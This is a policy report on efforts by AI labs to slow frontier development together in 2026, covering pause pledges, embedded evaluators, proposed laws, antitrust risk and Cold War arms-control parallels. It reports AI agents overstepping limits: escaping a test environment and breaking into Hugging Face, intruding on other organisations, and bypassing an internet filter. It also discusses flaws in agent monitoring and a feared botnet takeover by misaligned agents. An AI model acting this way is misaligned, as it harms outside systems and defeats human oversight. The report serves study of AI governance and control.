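Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B and promises to pause until its lead falls to three months. If B carries on, A resumes after three months with half its lead gone. If B also stops, the lead stays at six months and A's pause continues. B might value the longer pause if it feared a disaster. But a company that mainly wanted to catch up would carry on, and A's pause would let it close three months of the gap.

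Now suppose A promises to stop only for as long as B does. B stays six months behind whether it races or not, so it gains nothing by racing. If A needs two months to notice that B has secretly resumed, B gains two months, which is still less than the three it would gain under the other promise. A matching pledge therefore gives a follower a reason to slow down that a pledge tied to the leader's own position doesn't, provided the leader can see what the follower is doing.

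A pledge to pause while ahead can still be worth making. It lets the leader use part of its lead for safety work without anyone's permission, and a follower who catches up may learn from that work if the leader publishes it. But a lab could avoid pausing simply by doubting that it is ahead, and when several labs are close, each can sincerely doubt it.

### OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked outside systems

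In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That summer or autumn, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during security tests.

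OpenAI then slowed down twice. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and assigned engineers to secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to selected customers.

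OpenAI's September pause went further. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It could presumably go on developing weaker models.

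OpenAI set no end date for the pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It didn't quantify the cost, say how long the pause lasted, or name any outsider who had confirmed that training stopped. Its agreements with four outside evaluators, described earlier, date from November. A rival could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI had stopped training.

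No company invoked the clauses compared above in these events. Those clauses cover how far a company may relax its commitments, or must delay, because of its competitors. The trouble also began earlier in a model's development than most safety policies had assumed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that policies such as the *Preparedness Framework* had focused on deploying finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. An escape clause that depends on a rival's release does not apply to the rival's training, when its agents may already be able to break into other people's systems.

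### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

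Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

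Smaller research runs continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that they will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers can use small runs to test ideas that they later apply to the large one. The scope of the delay is also uncertain. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (CNN, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas the Associated Press story carried by WPXI mentions only training.

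Outsiders have a somewhat better chance of checking this pause than OpenAI's. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, who could probably notice a large training run. But a company can still keep a lot from the public, as the METR review shows. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, from Boston 25 News, reports that METR saw internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration inside the company. Anthropic's redactions then prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

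Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That concern is fair, but without the details the public can't compare the six weeks Anthropic gave up with the time it was gaining from AI-assisted research.

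Amodei called the delay a significant concession. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay is half its lead. It is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts six to twelve months behind. Anthropic also has to keep paying for its supply contracts during the delay. Investors did not seem worried, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise may have other causes and is a poor measure of the long-term cost, but the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than if the shares had fallen.

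### Did rivals slow down?

Competitors did not visibly match OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some risky training environments for several weeks in August, but it had just disclosed break-ins by its own models, which is enough to explain those steps. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR found that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier pace, based on data from the weeks when OpenAI was holding back.

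Some of these launches must have been in preparation for months, so their dates are weak evidence of whether a rival considered slowing down. The acceleration inside Anthropic is better evidence, since it concerns research under way at the time. Even so, Anthropic did not promise to match OpenAI's restraint, and OpenAI did not offer to keep pausing for as long as others joined it. OpenAI paused because of its own failures, so a competitor could treat the pauses as OpenAI's problem.

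OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence and shared safety standards, but it announced no new delay of its own. Two days later it announced the agreement to keep supplying SpaceX with the GPT-6 family. Two days is too little time to judge whether OpenAI will slow its training. In its proposal, OpenAI also complained that it had been making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

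In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects unilateral restraint to work more slowly, through what he calls a race to the top. He writes that Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that a leader can pull others along with more force, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field.

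There is some evidence that rivals copy safety commitments when doing so is easy. After Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced frameworks of their own, and thezvi gives Anthropic some of the credit. A pause is much harder to copy than a policy document, and a lab that refuses to copy it gains ground on the one that paused. Recruits and customers might eventually punish that lab, but only if they knew it had refused, and labs rarely announce decisions not to delay a training run.

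## The 2026 attempt by AI labs to slow down together

A lab that pauses alone loses ground to any rival that continues. In the second half of 2026, staff and then chief executives at the largest American labs argued that the labs should slow down together. By early December the labs had endorsed the idea in public, let some outside evaluators into their offices and signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but they had not agreed on how much to slow down or when.

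### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, among them Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Their reason was that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and nobody could say how much that would speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

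The signatories gave up little by endorsing it, because they wanted the option to slow down and weren't asking anyone to use it yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

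Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it on alignment. His version of pacing would not halt training, but outsiders would confirm that labs take enough time to make their models safe. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

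1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
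3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and also supported evaluator access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. Of the four, only Amodei and Altman are known to have promised anything specific that day, and both promised only to let evaluators in.

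### How an evaluator makes a promise checkable

Suppose Anthropic promises that a new model won't work on its successor for 14 days. OpenAI can't check this from outside, because the model would do the work on Anthropic's own computers and the successor might not come out for months. Someone inside Anthropic could check by comparing the date training finished with records of which models researchers used afterwards, and by talking to engineers. If that person publishes the answer, OpenAI may learn of a breach within weeks. In the repeated game described earlier, this cuts the number of rounds in which a lab can cheat unnoticed.

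The evaluator needs access to the right records, the freedom to publish, and the trust of rivals. Amodei's model is banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners answer to the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this as a concern.

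Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In earlier talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. It is also setting up lower tiers of access for other evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

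OpenAI had already tried a smaller version in the summer with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed. The terms of four of these arrangements differ a good deal:

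| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff with an office, company laptops and roughly the systems that Anthropic's risk teams use. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Needs no approval. Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
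| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, accompanied on site, with code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

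OpenAI's November terms give assessors less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR's own proposal supports the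 point.

Apollo's terms show how such limits could work. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI has quietly restarted a training run it had promised to pause. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Rivals could then learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer had said.

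Evaluators also have too few people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

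METR's November review, which faulted Anthropic's own risk report, is the best evidence that an embedded evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. But a rival deciding whether to match a slowdown would want the detailed estimates that Anthropic redacted. An evaluator could perhaps avoid this problem by reporting only whether a lab had stayed within an agreed limit.

A joint slowdown would also need somebody to compare the labs' speeds. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. That protects each company's secrets, but presumably also means that METR can't yet tell either lab whether the other is moving at the same speed.

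### The White House Accord and Amodei's five principles

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and does not set a pace for AI development. It may still have had some effect, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But California sued OpenAI that same week over what the state called a loss of control, so the company had other reasons to show that it was accepting scrutiny.

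Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough, because one company that backs out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei therefore proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out:

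1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before its release. They must also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
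4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance the next ones. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can stop the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the thresholds.

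The law would bind only frontier developers. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he does not suggest figures for the thresholds.

The waiting period is the most concrete of the five. Suppose each model helps to build its successor, which takes 120 days. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation to 180 days, an increase of 50%. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle from 30 days to 90. However fast building became, a lab could complete at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. This limit is what Amodei means when he compares the wait to a "control rod" in a reactor, a phrase quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays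 next frontier model*.

The wait would slow a lab by less than this, because older models could keep doing research in the meantime. A lab might also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none big enough to trigger the wait. The exemption for safety work would need policing, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also make the model more capable.

Anthropic is testing its own wait, but it lasts 14 days, which would still allow up to 26 generations a year. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier and begins when training ends. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

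### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They want to limit how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew. They also want labs to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test at the first threshold would be whether labs can monitor their models.

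This second idea is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei would have a regulator apply the thresholds, and his waiting period limits speed without setting a ceiling. OpenAI proposes a ceiling set through shared standards.

OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability, alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, and its perplexity is lower when it gave higher probabilities to the tokens that did come next. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores and proposed that developers commit to common limits until they could understand and monitor AI much better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores as logarithms: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model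 that began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the newer model about 47%. The next group of abilities would then arrive at about 50%. So the newer model is a few percentage points below the range that OpenAI thinks needs care, and differences in how labs measure could be larger than that gap. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. A lab that used harder or easier text would get different numbers for an equally capable model.

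Pachocki listed this problem along with others, one of which would matter even if every lab used the same test. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stop just short of the limit and keep improving its models by training them to reason better. The "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and OpenAI has not said which ones it means.

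OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. It gave no figure for the ceiling. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's limits. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI said in September that CAISI, state laws and a federal framework could all help, so the company doesn't seem to oppose regulation. Altman called the November proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprinted.

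An evaluator could check Amodei's waiting period from dates and usage records. To check OpenAI's ceiling, the labs would first have to agree on a test, keep it secret from the models and let someone else run it. The waiting period is therefore probably easier to verify, but a lab could obey it and still build a system that nobody understands.

### What binds the labs so far

The labs have made agreements with their evaluators, but they have not announced any agreement with each other to slow down. If Anthropic ended its 14-day trial, OpenAI would have no claim against it. The published accounts of the evaluator agreements describe confidentiality duties for the evaluators, but no penalty for a lab that ends their access early. Amodei's principles need an act of Congress, and the new Congress convenes in January. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and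 report critical incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

The labs' actions have been more substantial than their promises. METR is working inside Anthropic and has published a critical review. OpenAI has published scores that it regarded as commercially sensitive. Anthropic has delayed a training run. But each company made these decisions on its own and can reverse them, and might do so if a competitor pulled ahead.

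### The antitrust suit

The labs have not signed a pact partly because it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two competitors who agree to slow down may break this rule, though a company that slows down on its own does not.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made a deal to improve their products more slowly than competition would require when Amodei publicly proposed a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.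 They claim that subscribers would get less for their money as a result.

The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" doesn't commit him to any date or limit. Google's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a pact, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

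The plaintiffs do have some evidence. The heads of the companies' AI work replied within a day. OpenAI had also said in September that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, so the public exchange may have followed private ones. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. He was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, but a plaintiff's lawyer could read his statement as a decision to go ahead without permission. Federal class actions of this kind often take years, so the labs have to plan without knowing how a court would view their conduct.

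Joint safety testing carries less legal risk. Companies that share results from tests for dangerous behaviour can still compete on price, quality and speed, and courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. Congress also reduced the risk for joint research and standards bodies through a 1984 law that it later widened.

An agreed slowdown is much closer to what the law forbids. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution-control equipment, and they settled. A good motive may not help. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that a private group could not override that choice because it thought competition dangerous.

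AI labs could argue that a model that escapes control is more dangerous than a cheaply built bridge, and that customers lose little from a short wait. But that is much the same argument the engineers made.

This conflicts with the theory of repeated games. As the previous section explained, a follower has reason to slow down if the leader promises to pause only for as long as the follower does. A lawyer would see that promise as an offer and the follower's matching pause as acceptance. The labs' public statements avoid such conditional promises. Each describes what the company itself is doing, then urges others, or the government, to act. This is legally safer but gives rivals less reason to join.

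### What an exemption would need to contain

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let labs discuss thresholds, but it would not clearly protect them if they agreed to delay a training run. To support pacing, an exemption would have to name the permitted acts, such as exchanging test results, adopting a common waiting period and reporting to an evaluator whether each lab had kept to it. It should exclude prices, customers, wages and product plans.

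It would also need to stop private lawsuits. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this doesn't bind subscribers or state attorneys general, who can sue on their own. Only Congress could protect the companies from these suits. Congress has given similar protection before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement wouldn't work. A 2015 law protected companies that exchanged information about cyberattacks.

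Government supervision and an expiry date would make it harder to turn such an agreement into an ordinary cartel. New companies should be able to join on the same terms, or the founding members could write standards that only they can afford to meet. Labs could also verify that the others have paused without learning their plans, if each lab gives its training records to an evaluator who tells the others only whether it complied.

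A law that imposed the wait on everyone would mostly avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its competitors. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. The plaintiffs say they object to the labs deciding among themselves, not to the labs asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety.

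### Critics of the plan

Some critics suspect that the labs want rules that protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His 2026 principles also leave out smaller companies. These exemptions don't fully answer the charge, which is strongest for the most serious challengers. A company trying to catch up with the frontier would have to cross the thresholds, and would then need embedded evaluators, risk assessments and strong security all at once, while the incumbents have had years to build them.

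Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Amodei does ask for clear procedures before a regulator can block a model, and for evaluators outside the government. Neither protects a company well against a government that wants to use its power over AI for political ends. But without a regulator, decisions about whether to block a model stay with a few chief executives. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it has not proposed how society would do that.

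Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. The strongest version of this objection is that waiting periods add up. Two waits of 90 days come to almost six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. A year or so under his law could use up that lead if nothing useful happened in the meantime. Amodei answers that the United States should combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and data centres, so that China slows too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and easily large enough to allow for the precautions. But blocking China's access to chips would make it harder to win China's cooperation, the third step of Amodei's plan.

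Others think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. thezvi asks why he is confident that Anthropic would notice in time, and whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which Amodei's essay leaves unsettled.

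thezvi also doubts that the proposed law would have teeth. The big labs already test their models and hire outside testers, and a company could meet a duty to write risk reports without being candid. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it takes more seriously. Amodei's answer is the regulator's power to block a model, but the power depends on thresholds that he leaves an agency to choose. If the agency set them too high, a lab could comply with the whole law while building the systems he is worried about.

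## US–Soviet arms control: agreements that held and agreements that failed

AI labs that agree to slow down together risk violating antitrust law. Governments are free to make such agreements, but no court will enforce them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced that problem for more than forty years, while each prepared for nuclear war against the other, and they still signed many agreements. Some held for decades, but the Soviet Union broke one on an enormous scale and hid the violation for about fifteen years.

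### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Two rivals in an arms race would both be better off with the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is that each expects the other to cheat on a limit. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but states seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

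An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating in time but reveals little enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they go on arming.

In simplified notation, their model says that a state has no reason to cheat if

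d × [s + q(1 − s)] × S ≥ d × s × G − k

In each period, a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the other side discovers the attempt with probability q. As in the repeated game described earlier, d is the weight on the next period. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict, so it is the most that the agreement can offer a state for good behaviour. G is how much better off that state is with the finished weapon than after the other side catches and punishes it. The left side is what a state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

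Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 20, and a conflict would leave the inspecting state with 11 and the inspected state with 5, so avoiding it saves 4. Let d be 0.95, s be 0.2 and k be 0.5. If the secret weapon would raise the inspected state's share from 5 to 15, the inspecting state needs a 21% chance per period of catching a failed attempt. If the weapon would raise that share to 19, the inspecting state needs a 46% chance.

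The second condition limits how much inspectors may learn. With the weaker weapon, inspections can raise the inspecting side's expected result in a conflict from 11 to about 13.5 before it would do better by attacking. With the stronger weapon, the limit is about 12.7. The numbers are invented, but the model's general result is that a more decisive weapon requires closer inspection and also lowers the limit on how much inspectors may learn.

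The kind of weapon also affects whether states can agree to limit it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because shipyards took years to build them in plain view and spies could count them. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material were.

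Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it meant to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, because the United States was helping his opponents and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

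Coe and Vaynman tested their argument on two of the Cold War agreements described below, SALT I and the INF Treaty. They do not discuss the Baruch Plan in the article and did not use the Biological Weapons Convention as a test case, so those two are a harder test of their argument.

### The Baruch Plan: who goes first?

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work in every country, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there.

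The earlier American Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, and in his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a country that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

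The Baruch Plan would take effect in stages, and the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their existing ones only when the whole system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed to ban the bomb first and then set up controls under the Security Council, where it had a veto. Nuremberg.Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), which gives a Russian view, adds that Moscow would not allow inspection of its facilities while the Americans had a nuclear monopoly.

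Both proposed orders of steps would have required one side to cooperate alone for a while. Under Baruch's, foreign inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and factories were while American bombers could still attack them. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither government could be sure of surviving if the other cheated during that time, and Jervis thought the loss from being cheated in this way mattered most.

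Both countries hedged by continuing their bomb programmes. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from about 9 bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949. The Soviet Union continued a crash programme, which spies inside the American project had helped. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

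The trade-off partly explains this failure, since inspection was most dangerous to the weaker and more secretive side. It doesn't explain the quarrel over the veto or over who should disarm first, and historians doubt that better terms would have helped. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, papers from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such radical plans can attract wide support that turns out to be fragile or cynical. A government may back international control partly because it expects the other side to refuse.

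### SALT I and the ABM Treaty: limits on what a satellite could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines. The United States accepted the lower number because it had more bombers and warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date. It limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one.

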